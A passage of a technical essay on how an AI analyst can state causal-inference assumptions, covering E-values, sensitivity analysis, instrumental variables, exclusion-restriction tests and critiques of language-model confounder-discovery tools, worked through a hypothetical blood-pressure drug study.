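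Nobody has yet tested whether these guidelines improve real work. They also require the user to know the assumptions before asking the question. The procedure prompt resembles a request from someone who knows which method to use but has forgotten, or never learned, its assumptions. Such a user will probably get working code and a correct description of it, but most of the models tested would not mention the assumption. Expertise may not be enough protection either. Zhang and Coston cite a study at Anthropic in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices about matters such as outcome measures and comparison methods.

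## Unconfoundedness: naming the missing causes and how strong they would have to be

If an AI analyst writes only that "there may be unmeasured confounding," the reader can't tell a solid estimate from a weak one, because the same is true of every observational study. The warning also leaves out the direction of the error. In the blood-pressure study, doctors may have held the drug back from frail patients, who were more likely to die anyway, and the estimate of −5 points would then overstate the drug's benefit. But they may also have prescribed it mainly to patients with the most dangerous blood pressure, which would make the estimate understate the benefit.

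A useful statement identifies the suspected cause, the direction of its bias, the reason it is missing from the data, and how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. The reason it is missing shows whether the data could be recovered. If an extract left out blood-pressure readings, the hospital can look them up, but doctors may never have written down their impression of a patient's frailty.

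Human researchers often fail to do this too. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, examined 87 papers that reported the E-value, a measure of sensitivity to hidden causes. Only 34 of them named a specific variable that the analysis had missed. Of 69 comparison papers from the same journals, 52 did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all, as VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) point out in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*.

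### Drawing the causes to choose the controls

A causal diagram is a drawing of the variables with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the blood-pressure study, frailty and initial blood pressure each have arrows to the drug and to death. The drug has an arrow to blood pressure three months later, which has an arrow to death.

Researchers can use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's back-door criterion to choose a set of controls, called an adjustment set, from such a drawing. A back-door path is any path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. The controls must block every back-door path and must not include anything the treatment affects. Controlling for a variable on a path normally blocks the path, unless the variable is a *collider*, meaning that two arrows on the path point into it. A collider already blocks the path, and controlling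 for it, or for something it causes, opens the path.

Here the adjustment set is frailty and initial blood pressure. If the records lack frailty, no set of recorded variables is sufficient. But a missing cause doesn't always bias the estimate. If doctors judged frailty only by a walking test and the records contain the result, controlling for that result blocks the confounding path through frailty, so the analyst doesn't need data on frailty itself.

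Adjusting for a *mediator*, a variable through which the treatment works, can erase a real effect from the estimate. Suppose treatment was as good as random and the drug saves lives only by lowering blood pressure. After three months, 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated patients have reached the target pressure. With or without the drug, patients at the target die at a rate of 7.5% and the others at 17.5%. These figures reproduce the recorded death rates of 10% and 15%, but the drug makes no difference among patients with the same later pressure, so the adjusted estimate is wrongly zero. In the scenario where the drug does nothing, adjusting for frailty gives zero by the same arithmetic, and that estimate is correct. The analyst can distinguish the two cases only by knowing the order of events.

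Conditioning on a collider can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose a useless drug is assigned at random, and half of each group is frail. Frail patients die at a rate of 20% and robust patients at 5%, so 12.5% of each group die. Attendance at a follow-up clinic is a collider if it depends on both the drug and frailty. Suppose everyone on the drug attends, but only frail patients attend without it. Among those who attend, 12.5% of the treated and 20% of the untreated die, so an analysis of clinic records would suggest that the drug saves 7.5 lives per hundred patients. Even a characteristic recorded before treatment can be a collider, as in Ding's simulation with two hidden causes.

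The choice of controls can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. In *Facilitating the Adoption of Causal Inference Methods Through LLM-Empowered Co-Pilot*, Berrevoets, Piskorz and colleagues (2025) report results from CATE-B, a language-model assistant for effect estimation. They ran nine estimation methods on a dataset about sodium intake and blood pressure in which the true effect was 1.05. With age as the only control, every method gave a positive estimate, mostly close to 1. After proteinuria (protein in the urine) was added as a control, all nine estimates were negative, and several were near −1. Proteinuria may be a collider, since sodium intake and high blood pressure can both plausibly raise it, although Berrevoets and colleagues do not discuss this. The choice of controls changed the estimates far more than the choice of method did, and a reader told only that "we adjusted for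 relevant covariates" could not have known this.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Once the diagram has shown which cause is missing, the analyst can work out how strong it would need to be. Suppose the drug does nothing and frailty accounts for the whole difference in deaths. Let frailty be *a* times as common among untreated patients as among treated ones, and let frail patients be *b* times as likely to die as robust ones. If a share *p* of the untreated patients are frail, the untreated death rate divided by the treated death rate is

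(1 + (b − 1)p) / (1 + (b − 1)p/a).

This ratio grows with *p*, so it is largest when every untreated patient is frail. Setting p = 1 gives

B = ab / (a + b − 1).

Ding and VanderWeele (2015) call B the bounding factor in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*. They prove that the same limit holds for hidden causes of any kind, including several at once and causes with many levels. In the general version, *a* is the largest ratio between the groups in how common any one level is, and *b* is the largest ratio of risk between any two levels within a treatment group. The phrase "without assumptions" in the title applies to statements of the form "to explain this result, *a* and *b* must satisfy this inequality", but saying that *a* is 2 is an assumption.

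The observed risk ratio is 0.67, and its inverse is 1.5. Hidden confounding can therefore explain the result only if B is at least 1.5. To get a single number, VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, set the two associations equal. Writing E for their common value and R for the ratio to be explained, E² / (2E − 1) = R, which gives

E = R + √(R(R − 1)).

This is the *E-value*, which in the example is 1.5 + √0.75 = 2.37. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend computing it for the end of the confidence interval nearer to no effect. The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.54 to 0.83, and the inverse of 0.83 is 1.21, so the E-value for that end is 1.71. A hidden cause with both associations at 1.71 could move the interval enough to include no effect.

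The E-value, here 2.37, is the smallest value that the larger of the two associations can take if confounding is to explain the whole estimate, as *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) sets out formally. The smaller association can be lower, down to 1.5, if the larger one makes up for it. In the scenario where the drug does nothing, frailty is twice as common among the untreated and makes death four times as likely. The first association is below 2.37, but the bounding factor is 2 × 4 / 5 = 1.6, more than the 1.5 needed. With frailty twice as common among the untreated, it would have to make death at least three times as likely to explain the estimate.

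A cause that reaches the E-value still may not explain the result, because the formula describes the worst case, in which every untreated patient has the trait. If only half of them did, a trait with both associations at 2.37 would produce a ratio of 1.31, below 1.5. The frailty scenario, with two thirds of the untreated patients frail, produces exactly 1.5.

The right point of comparison is often the smallest effect that would justify using the drug, rather than no effect at all. Suppose the drug has side effects and is worth using only if it saves at least one life per hundred patients. If the risk of death without the drug is 15%, the drug must lower it to 14% or less, and the threshold is a true risk ratio of 14/15, or 0.93. To weaken the estimate to that threshold, hidden confounding has to account only for a ratio of 1.5 / 1.07 = 1.4, which gives an E-value of 2.15.

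| To bring the result down to | Estimate | Interval limit nearer no effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | 2.37 | 1.71 |
| One life saved per hundred | 2.15 | 1.51 |

The figures in the second row depend on the assumed risk without the drug. With 12.5% instead of 15%, the 2.15 becomes 2.10.

An AI analyst that fits a logistic regression gets an odds ratio rather than a risk ratio, and can easily put the wrong number into the E-value formula. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the usual conversions, which use the odds ratio unchanged if fewer than 15% of people have the outcome and its square root otherwise. In the example, the inverted odds ratio is 1.59 and the death rate is close to 15%. The unchanged odds ratio gives an E-value of 2.55, and its square root gives 1.83. The analyst has the two risks and should use them directly.

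With 240,000 patients in the same proportions, the E-value for the estimate would still be 2.37. The E-value for the interval limit would rise from 1.71 to 2.30, but it could never pass 2.37 however large the study, whereas a p-value would keep shrinking as patients were added. VanderWeele and Ding use two findings about breastfeeding to show how much the two measures can differ. The link with less childhood leukaemia has a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8, while the link with less ovarian cancer has a p-value of 0.006 and an E-value of 3.4.

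### Deciding whether such a cause is plausible

Whether an E-value of 2.37 is high or low depends on how strong the hidden causes could be. VanderWeele and Ding's main example involves infants fed only formula, who were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as those who were only breastfed. The study had not adjusted for smoking. VanderWeele and Ding suppose that smoking is up to twice as common among mothers who do not breastfeed and raises the infant's risk up to fourfold, the same strengths as frailty in the blood-pressure example. The bounding factor is again 1.6, which could wipe out the drug's effect but here leaves a risk ratio of at least 2.4.

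The comparison can also count against a finding. *Causality or confounding?* describes a meta-analysis in which women who took antidepressants had 1.41 times the risk of miscarriage, with an E-value of 2.17. The researchers suspected heavy drinking. They judged from other studies that its associations with both antidepressant use and miscarriage were above 2.17, and concluded that alcohol could explain the result. Their argument depended less on the E-value than on naming a cause and having outside evidence about its strength.

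When no outside study has measured the missing cause, analysts often compare it with covariates they have measured, which is called *benchmarking*. VanderWeele and Ding suggest leaving out each measured covariate in turn, and *Contextualizing E-values for Interpretable Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding Analyses* (2020) proposes an "Observed Covariate E-value" for the same purpose. In *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, Sjölander and Greenland (2022) reanalysed data on 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. After adjustment for 14 covariates, patients who had used anti-inflammatory painkillers had 1.15 times the risk of a later psychiatric diagnosis, which gives an E-value of 1.57. One of the covariates, recent pain or fever, had an odds ratio of 1.45 with painkiller use and a hazard ratio of 1.8 with the diagnosis. Those two figures give a bounding factor of about 1.16. An additional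 unmeasured trait as strong as pain or fever could therefore be just enough to explain the result, which is more informative than the E-value alone.

A benchmark still depends on the judgment that the missing cause is no stronger than the recorded ones. Analysts record what is easy to record, and frailty may well matter more to survival than anything in a billing file. In the running example, the records hold only treatment and death, so there is nothing to benchmark against.

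For linear regression, Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed a counterpart to the E-value in 2020, the *robustness value*. It is the share of the remaining variation in the treatment, and also in the outcome, that a hidden cause would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. The robustness value x solves

x² / (1 − x) = t² / df,

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and df is the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients. For the 2,400 patients, t is about 3.71 in size and df is 2,398, so x is 0.073. A hidden cause that explains 7.3% of the variation in who took the drug and 7.3% of the remaining variation in deaths would be enough.

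As with the E-value, one share can be below the threshold if the other is high enough. If the hidden cause explains a share D of the treatment and a share Y of the outcome, Y × D / (1 − D) must reach t²/df, which is 0.0057 here. Frailty in the do-nothing scenario explains 11.1% of treatment but only 4.6% of deaths, and 0.046 × 0.111 / 0.889 is 0.0057, just enough to meet the condition. This scale is useful because analysts can compute the same shares for each measured covariate and say what a hidden cause "as strong as age" or "twice as strong as age" would do. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) notes that Chernozhukov and colleagues have since extended the robustness value beyond linear models.

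For the blood-pressure study, a statement that uses all this might read: "The records do not show how frail patients were, because doctors judged frailty by eye and did not code it. They probably prescribed the drug less often to frail patients, who die more often anyway, so the estimate probably makes the drug look more effective than it is. If frailty were twice as common among untreated patients and made death four times as likely, the drug could have no effect." An AI analyst should then say where the 2 and the 4 come from, or that they are guesses.

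### Matched pairs and outcomes the drug cannot change

*Rosenbaum bounds* suit studies that pair each treated patient with an untreated one who has the same measured covariates. The analyst assumes that hidden differences make one partner's odds of treatment at most Γ (gamma) times the other's. At Γ = 1, both partners were equally likely to be treated. If the drug does nothing and exactly one patient in a pair died, the probability that it was the untreated one is at most Γ/(1 + Γ). The analyst sets the probability to this maximum and raises Γ until the result is no longer statistically significant.

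Pairing the 2,400 patients arbitrarily would give about 162 pairs in which only the untreated patient died and 102 in which only the treated one did. The result stops being significant at the usual two-sided 5% level when Γ is about 1.2. This makes the result look far more fragile than the E-value of 1.71 for the interval limit does, because Rosenbaum's worst case allows the hidden cause to predict death almost perfectly. If *b* grows without limit in the bounding factor, B approaches *a*, and the figure for the interval limit also falls to 1.21. A report that gives Γ without this explanation will make the same data look alarming to readers used to E-values.

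An analyst can use *negative controls* to look for signs of the hidden cause itself. A negative control outcome is one that the treatment cannot affect but the suspected cause can. The vaccine study by Jackson and colleagues used deaths and hospital stays before the influenza season. For the blood-pressure drug, an analyst could use deaths from cancer within the year. The drug has had no time to change these, but they would be more common among frail patients. If treated patients also died of cancer less often, frailty or something like it would be the likely reason. A negative control exposure is a treatment that cannot affect the outcome but goes to the same kind of people, such as a routine eye test. If people who had the eye test also died less often, the analyst should suspect that healthier people were seeking out care.

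Small numbers can make a negative control misleading. Suppose 20 treated and 30 untreated patients died of cancer. The risk ratio is 0.67, the same as for deaths overall, which is a warning sign. But its 95% interval runs from 0.38 to 1.17, and an AI analyst that reports "no significant association with the negative control" would wrongly reassure readers. The report should give the estimate and interval, and say which suspected cause the control could have detected.

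### What critics say about E-values

Because the E-value needs only the risk ratio, a program can add it to any report with one line of code. *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* (Ioannidis, Tan and Blum, 2019) warns that such automation may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. This concern is greater for an AI analyst, which can write a fluent sentence about the E-value without knowing anything about how doctors prescribed.

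Blum and colleagues collected 516 E-values from the 87 papers, and only 19 of the papers related them to the strength of confounders one might expect in the field. The researchers can hardly have based their conclusions about confounding on the size of the E-value, since the median was 1.82 where they thought confounding unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it likely.

Papers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same E-value. *Association between potentially inappropriate medications and 30-day outcomes among hospitalized older adults* reports an E-value of 1.16 for the interval limit of one finding and counts it among the results that support robustness. *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* also reports 1.16, but calls this robustness "only modest" and warns against reading E-values as evidence of causality.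 The second reading is right, because very weak confounding would be enough to undermine either finding. *Geotemporospatial and causal inference epidemiological analysis of US survey*, a study of cannabis and birth defects, makes a much worse error by treating E-values above 1.25 as a general sign of causation. VanderWeele and Ding deliberately proposed no cut-off, and a risk ratio of only 1.05 would pass this one.

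VanderWeele and Mathur agree that E-values are often misused and respond with reporting rules. Researchers should give the E-value for the interval as well as the estimate, which 33 of the 87 papers did not do. They should also discuss which specific confounders may be missing, and compare the E-value with associations from earlier studies or from their own covariates. VanderWeele and Mathur suspect that researchers report E-values mainly when they are large, so they want journals to require some sensitivity analysis every time. An AI analyst could routinely follow these rules, which address careless use but leave open whether the E-value is very informative when used properly.

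Sjölander and Greenland tested that with the Swedish data. They treated the 14 covariates as the complete set of confounders and pretended that some were unmeasured, so they knew the true risk ratio. With nothing controlled, the risk ratio was 1.24 instead of 1.15, a bias of only 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. But the true values of *a* and *b* for the omitted covariates were at least 9.93 and 261. They are this large because they come from comparing the most extreme combinations of the 14 covariates, such as patients with every risk factor and patients with none, however few such patients exist. Putting these values into the formula gave a lower bound of 0.13 for a true ratio of 1.15. With the five most influential covariates controlled, the bias was below 1%, but the bound was still only 0.70. It did not rise above 1 until 11 of the 14 were controlled.

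This explains why critics have faulted the E-value for opposite reasons. Ioannidis and colleagues worried that a high E-value reassures too much, because many modest confounders could together exceed it. Greenland and others worried that a low one would discredit sound studies, because controlling for strong factors such as age also removes much of the bias from hidden factors related to them. Both were right about the Swedish data, where the associations far exceeded the E-value but the bias was small.

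VanderWeele and colleagues have answered that researchers can imagine grouping the hidden causes into a few coarse categories that capture nearly all of the bias, and then judge the associations of those categories. Sjölander and Greenland agree that this would shrink the numbers, but doubt that anyone could judge the associations of such imaginary categories. Both sides accept one use of the E-value, as a quick check on whether a single known but unmeasured confounder deserves a closer look. VanderWeele and Mathur would also use it in studies that have controlled for every known confounder, but Sjölander and Greenland think such studies are rare.

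*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* adds that some E-value analyses assume two equal associations and a confounder present in everyone exposed. The derivation above shows that these assumptions describe the worst case, so they make results look more fragile than a rarer confounder would. An AI analyst with an estimate of how common frailty is should put it into the formula with *p* to get a more realistic answer.

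### Hidden causes proposed by language models

If the useful part of a sensitivity analysis is naming the missing cause, language models seem well placed to help because they were trained on much of the medical literature. Most systems built so far are designed to do something more ambitious than list possible missing causes.

In *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference*, Lee, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave medical language models a library of cardiology textbooks and access to research abstracts. The data were Taiwanese insurance records of patients with acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. An algorithm grouped patients by their covariates, agents reasoned about which of those covariates were confounders, and clinical experts reviewed the suggestions. The agents made sensible choices, such as hypertension,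 heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease. But they were choosing among covariates already in the records, so the result is little evidence of whether they can find unmeasured confounders.

Lee and colleagues judged success by the width of the confidence intervals. The average width fell from 0.260 to 0.133 for one of the two treatments after three rounds. Narrower intervals show that estimates vary less from sample to sample, not that they are closer to the truth. They also read persistently wide intervals as a sign of unobserved confounders, but a wide interval could equally mean that the data included few similar patients.

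In *VIGOR+*, Zhu and Liu (2025) asked a language model, GLM-4.5, both to name a hidden confounder and to invent data for it. The dataset holds 10,000 pairs of low-weight American twins, the "treatment" is being the heavier twin, and the outcome is death within a year. GLM-4.5 proposed "placental function efficiency" and generated a value for every infant. Zhu and Liu then tested whether adding these values improved the fit of a separate statistical model. The gain was 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.0026 across runs. They describe this as a gap between plausible suggestions and statistically useful ones. The evidence comes from one dataset and one language model, and Zhu and Liu call the gain significant in one place and not significant in another. But the gap is unsurprising, because GLM-4.5 could infer an infant's placental function only from general knowledge and the columns already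 in the file.

VIGOR+ feeds the test result back to the language model and prompts it for another suggestion. In the third round the model proposed a "prenatal care quality index", which passed the test with a gain of 0.0112, and the estimated effect moved from −0.0092 to −0.0055. Zhu and Liu interpret this as a reduction in bias because the new estimate is close to a reference value of about −0.005, but they give no citation for that value. More fundamentally, the quality of prenatal care cannot confound the comparison, because twins share a pregnancy and each pair has one heavier and one lighter twin, so it is the same in both groups. Placental function can differ between twins, so it was the better suggestion, but the feedback loop discarded it because the invented numbers for prenatal care fitted better.

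CATE-B uses the language model for a narrower job. Algorithms first draw a causal diagram from the data, but this usually leaves the direction of some arrows open. The model then uses research abstracts to propose a direction for each of these arrows, with a confidence level. To choose controls, the system takes each adjustment set that is valid for the diagram and finds the arrows that would invalidate it if reversed. It scores the set by the least certain of those arrows and picks the set with the highest score. If the least certain arrow has 60% confidence for one set and 85% for another, it picks the second.

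This is a sensible way to avoid relying on a shaky claim, and it lets the report state which arrow matters most and the evidence for it. It depends on the model's confidence being reliable, which Berrevoets and colleagues do not test. Their experiments compare discovery algorithms and estimation methods but do not isolate the rule's effect. The rule also reverses arrows only between recorded variables, one at a time, so it cannot account for an unrecorded cause such as frailty. In the sodium data, one of the six discovery algorithms led to the set containing proteinuria and to estimates with the wrong sign. CATE-B ends each session with a list of the assumptions made. Berrevoets and colleagues say this ensures that no incorrect ones are made, but a list can only give a knowledgeable user the chance to object.

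A model's list of suspected causes is therefore best used as a set of questions to investigate. An analyst can ask clinicians how they chose patients, look for a missing column in another database, or search for published associations to compare with the E-value. The list cannot show that every confounder has been found, and a short list is not evidence that confounding is weak. Adjusting for values that a model generated for an unmeasured variable gives no reason to believe the bias is gone, because those values are not measurements. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Zhu and Liu checked whether their systems could name a real confounder removed from the data. Sjölander and Greenland's method of hiding known covariates would make this test straightforward and would also show how strong each omitted cause was.

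## The exclusion restriction: saying how an instrument could reach the outcome by another route

An analyst who doubts that the records contain every confounder can sometimes use an instrument. The estimate then doesn't depend on having measured frailty, but it does depend on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls this the "most critical and typically most controversial" assumption of the method. If an AI analyst writes only that "the instrument is assumed to be valid", readers have no basis for judging whether the assumption is plausible.

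### From prescribing habits to an estimate

Some doctors prescribe a drug more readily than others, so two similar patients may get different treatment because they attend different clinics. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* (Walker, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) lists such preferences among the common instruments in medicine, along with distance to a hospital and random assignment in trials where some people don't comply.

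Suppose a second, larger study of the blood-pressure drug covers 120,000 patients, half of them at clinics that prescribe it often.

| | High-prescribing clinics | Other clinics | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who get the drug | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Patients who die within a year | 11% | 12% | −1 point |

The estimated effect is the second difference divided by the first, −1 / 0.20 = −5 percentage points. To see why, take 100 patients who could have attended either kind of clinic. Forty would get the drug at both (*always-takers*), 40 would get it at neither (*never-takers*), and 20 would get it only at a high-prescribing clinic (the compliers). If the clinic affects deaths only through the drug, the 80 always-takers and never-takers have the same outcomes at either clinic. The one death avoided must then be among the 20 compliers, which lowers their death rate by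 5 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from −6.8 to −3.2. With only 2,400 patients, as in the first study, it would run from −17.8 to +7.8, because the division magnifies sampling error too.

The calculation needs four assumptions, and an AI analyst should state each one separately because they fail for different reasons.

*Relevance* means that the instrument changes treatment, and the data can confirm it. In a study of smoking treatments that Walker and colleagues describe, doctors who had previously prescribed the drug varenicline were 24 percentage points more likely to prescribe it to later patients. Analysts usually look for an F-statistic above 10. This statistic reflects both the sample size and the strength of the link between instrument and treatment. It is about 5,000 in this study, but a high value is no evidence for the other three assumptions.

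*Independence* means that the kind of clinic a patient attends is unrelated to how that patient would fare. It fails if high-prescribing clinics serve richer neighbourhoods with healthier residents. An analyst can compare recorded ages and diagnoses between clinics, but not frailty that nobody recorded.

*Exclusion* is about what else the clinics do for their patients, so it could fail even if a lottery sent patients to clinics. It would fail if doctors who favour this drug also prescribed more statins or saw their patients more often. *An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation* gives the example of doctors who prescribe a nausea medicine with their preferred chemotherapy, which would bias a comparison of side effects.

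*Monotonicity* means that no patient would get the drug at an ordinary clinic but not at a high-prescribing one. Walker and colleagues report that surveys of doctors make a strict version implausible, because treatment decisions vary so much. A violation can reverse the sign of the estimate. In *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal (2026) give a hypothetical example. In one half of the population, 20% are compliers with an effect of 1, and in the other half, 10% are *defiers*, who do the opposite of what the instrument encourages, with an effect of 4. The standard estimate is −2, although both effects are positive.

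If all four assumptions hold, −5 is the average effect among compliers, who are about 20% of the patients. Nobody can identify individual compliers, because the records show what each patient got at one kind of clinic but not what the other kind would have prescribed. The estimate does not cover patients whom every doctor would treat, who may be at greatest risk.

Adding covariates can change whose effect the estimate describes, because common regressions weight groups of compliers differently. Słoczyński and colleagues show this with a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon. In the full sample of 23,441 people, three methods all found about one extra outpatient visit in six months. Among the 58 people in three-person households, the same methods gave 4.0, 2.8 and 2.3 extra visits. That subsample is tiny, but a reader who saw only "we used two-stage least squares with controls" would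 not know which average the analyst had computed.

### Why a small side route matters so much

Suppose high-prescribing clinics also give better general care, which lowers deaths among their patients by half a point. Only half of the one-point difference is then due to the drug, and the estimate should be −0.5 / 0.20 = −2.5. If better care lowers deaths by a full point, nothing is left for the drug to explain. In general,

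estimate = effect on compliers + direct effect / 0.20,

where the direct effect is the change in deaths that the clinic causes by other routes, averaged over all its patients. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies it by five. The care reaches every patient, but the calculation credits its whole benefit to the 20% whose treatment the clinic changed. An instrument that shifted treatment by 80 points would multiply the same direct effect by only 1.25.

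Half a point is five deaths per thousand patients, or about 4% of the deaths at ordinary clinics. Closer follow-up could plausibly achieve that.

Bias from failures of independence grows in the same way. In the earlier scenario where the drug does nothing, frailty had to be 33 points more common among untreated patients to explain the −5 points. Here it would need to be only 7 points more common at the ordinary clinics, because frailty changes risk by 15 points, and 7% of that is about one point. The instrument is an improvement only if patients differ much less between clinics than between treatment groups.

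In simulations, *Assessing causal treatment effect estimation when using large observational datasets* found that even a small direct effect of the instrument on the outcome biased instrumental-variable estimates at every sample size, up to 200,000. When the direct effect was moderate, the estimates were worse than those from ordinary regression and clustered tightly around a wrong value. Instrumental-variable estimation can magnify small violations in this way, which may help explain why GPT-5.3's estimates were furthest off on the instrumental-variable questions in the benchmark by Sawarni and colleagues.

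### What the tests can and cannot detect

Although no test can confirm exclusion, some can expose a bad instrument. One kind needs only a finer breakdown of the records. Suppose the clinics' figures, per 1,000 patients, are these:

| | High-prescribing clinics | Other clinics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Got the drug and died | 52 | 36 |
| Got the drug and survived | 548 | 364 |
| No drug and died | 58 | 84 |
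| No drug and survived | 342 | 516 |

Ding's check of the flu-shot experiment used *instrumental inequalities*, which Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl derived in 1997 from independence, exclusion and monotonicity. In this table, the inequalities require the high-prescribing clinics to have at least as many patients as the others in the first two rows, and at most as many in the last two. Słoczyński and colleagues explain that each difference is a count of compliers, which cannot be negative. Here, 52 − 36 = 16 compliers would die with the drug and 84 − 58 = 26 would die without it. With 200 compliers per 1,000 patients, the death rates are 8% and 13%, and the difference is again −5 points.

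The data pass the check, but they would also pass if the drug did nothing. Suppose the drug has no effect, but better care at the high-prescribing clinics reduces deaths from 36 to 32 among always-takers, from 24 to 20 among compliers and from 60 to 58 among never-takers. The table would still show 32 + 20 = 52 deaths among treated patients at those clinics and 58 among untreated patients, and its other cells would also stay the same. The check would fail only if deaths among treated patients at the high-prescribing clinics were below 36 per thousand instead of 52.

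Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, first presented in 1995, derives a weaker version of the test that does not assume monotonicity. It requires, for example, that the share at one kind of clinic who got no drug and died, plus the share at the other kind who got no drug and survived, be at most 1. The largest of the four such sums here is 0.58, so this version would miss even larger violations. If treatment is a continuous dose, there may be no possible test. Pearl shows that normally distributed data always pass, and conjectures that the same holds for any continuous treatment.

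A failed test is more useful than a pass, especially if the instrument was randomised, because failing Pearl's version then points to a direct effect of the instrument on the outcome. Słoczyński and colleagues consider these tests underused. They add that a pass is least informative when the instrument strongly affects treatment, and with perfect compliance the data satisfy the inequalities automatically.

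With two or more instruments, analysts can run an *over-identification test*, which checks whether the instruments give the same estimate. But instruments that share a flaw can give the same wrong estimate. If a new guideline raised prescribing by 10 points and came with better care that lowered deaths by half a point, using the guideline as an instrument would also give −5 for a drug that does nothing. Valid instruments can also give different estimates if the drug works differently for their compliers. Parente and Santos Silva (2012), in *A cautionary note on tests of overidentifying restrictions*, argue that such tests give little information about whether the underlying assumptions hold. An AI analyst should therefore not report "the over-identification test was not significant" as support for exclusion.

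Another check uses people whose treatment the instrument cannot change. If the instrument still predicts their outcomes, it must be related to those outcomes in some other way. *Beyond plausibly exogenous* (van Kippersluis and Rietveld, 2018) describes an example. Economists had used quarter of birth as an instrument for schooling, because school-leaving laws kept some children in school longer depending on their birthday. John Bound and David Jaeger found that earnings also varied with quarter of birth among men born in the nineteenth century, whom those laws had not affected.

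A comparison group can test for another route to the outcome only if it is exposed to that route. *Long term outcomes and causal modelling*, a Norwegian study plan, uses local preferences for compulsory psychiatric care as an instrument and checks it on people with no contact with mental health services. This check could reveal general differences between areas, but not whether areas with more compulsory care also have better or worse psychiatric care in other respects, because people outside the services never receive that care.

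For the blood-pressure drug, a better group would be patients at the same clinics with normal blood pressure, who would never get the drug but would benefit from closer follow-up. Suppose there are 120,000 of them, and 2.3% die at high-prescribing clinics compared with 2.5% elsewhere. The difference is small, but its 95% interval (0.03 to 0.37 percentage points) excludes zero, so exclusion or independence has probably failed.

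### Allowing for a direct effect of limited size

Discarding every instrument with a detectable flaw would waste information, and few instruments are perfect. In 2012 Timothy Conley, Christian Hansen and Peter Rossi proposed replacing the assumption of no direct effect with a stated range. Their model is

Y = βA + γZ + ε,

where β is the effect of the treatment, γ the direct effect of the instrument and ε everything else. The ordinary method sets γ to zero. In the simplest version of theirs, the analyst chooses a range for γ, subtracts γZ from the outcome for each value in that range, and computes the usual estimate and confidence interval. The reported interval runs from the lowest limit found to the highest.

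| Deaths prevented by better care, per 100 patients | Estimated effect of the drug | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −5 | −6.8 to −3.2 |
| 0 to 0.25 | −5 to −3.75 | −6.8 to −1.9 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −5 to −2.5 | −6.8 to −0.7 |
| 0 to 1 | −5 to 0 | −6.8 to +1.8 |

The analyst can instead give γ a probability distribution. A normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of a quarter of a point each gives an interval of −6.8 to −0.7, about the same as the third row.

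Working backwards avoids having to choose a range. The estimate stops being statistically significant when better care prevents 0.64 deaths per 100 patients. At 0.8, the drug's estimated benefit falls to one life saved per hundred, the smallest that would justify its side effects, and at 1 it falls to zero. *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (2026) examines the same question for a common model of yes-or-no outcomes. The basic method also assumes the drug has the same effect on everyone. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (2026) develops a version that lets effects differ between people and does not need monotonicity.

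None of this measures the direct effect. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld suggest estimating it in a group whose treatment the instrument cannot change. Their example is Catholic high schools in the United States, where researchers had used being Catholic as an instrument for attendance. The ordinary instrumental-variable estimate was a 25 percentage point increase in graduation rates, five times the estimate from plain regression. But among pupils in public eighth grades, almost none of whom went on to a Catholic high school, Catholics also had better results. Correcting for that direct effect reduced the estimate to 1.2 points, with a standard error of 4.5.

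The correction assumes that the direct effect is the same in both groups, and Van Kippersluis and Rietveld caution against relying heavily on the corrected figure. Among patients with normal blood pressure, a 0.2-point reduction in deaths from better care is 8% of the 2.5% who would otherwise die. If better care also lowers deaths by 0.2 points among patients with high blood pressure, the drug's estimated effect becomes −4. If it instead prevents 8% of deaths in that group, it lowers deaths by 0.96 points, and the drug's estimated effect is only −0.2. The correction therefore leaves most of the benefit or almost none, depending on whether better care is assumed to prevent the same number of points or the same proportion of deaths in each group, and an AI analyst could easily make either assumption without mentioning it.

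### Genetic instruments and mass-produced papers

In Mendelian randomisation, the instrument is a genetic variant. People inherit variants largely by chance, so a variant that raises cholesterol, for example, can help researchers estimate cholesterol's effect on the heart. The main threat to exclusion is pleiotropy, where a variant affects the outcome through some other trait. Because most common variants shift a trait only slightly, even weak pleiotropy can produce a large bias.

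Researchers often use many genetic variants at once and plot each one's association with the outcome against its association with the trait. If every variant is valid, the points should lie near a line through the origin whose slope is the causal effect. *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments* introduced MR-Egger, which allows the line to have a nonzero intercept. *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments* explains that this intercept estimates the average pleiotropic effect. The slope then estimates the causal effect even if every variant is invalid.

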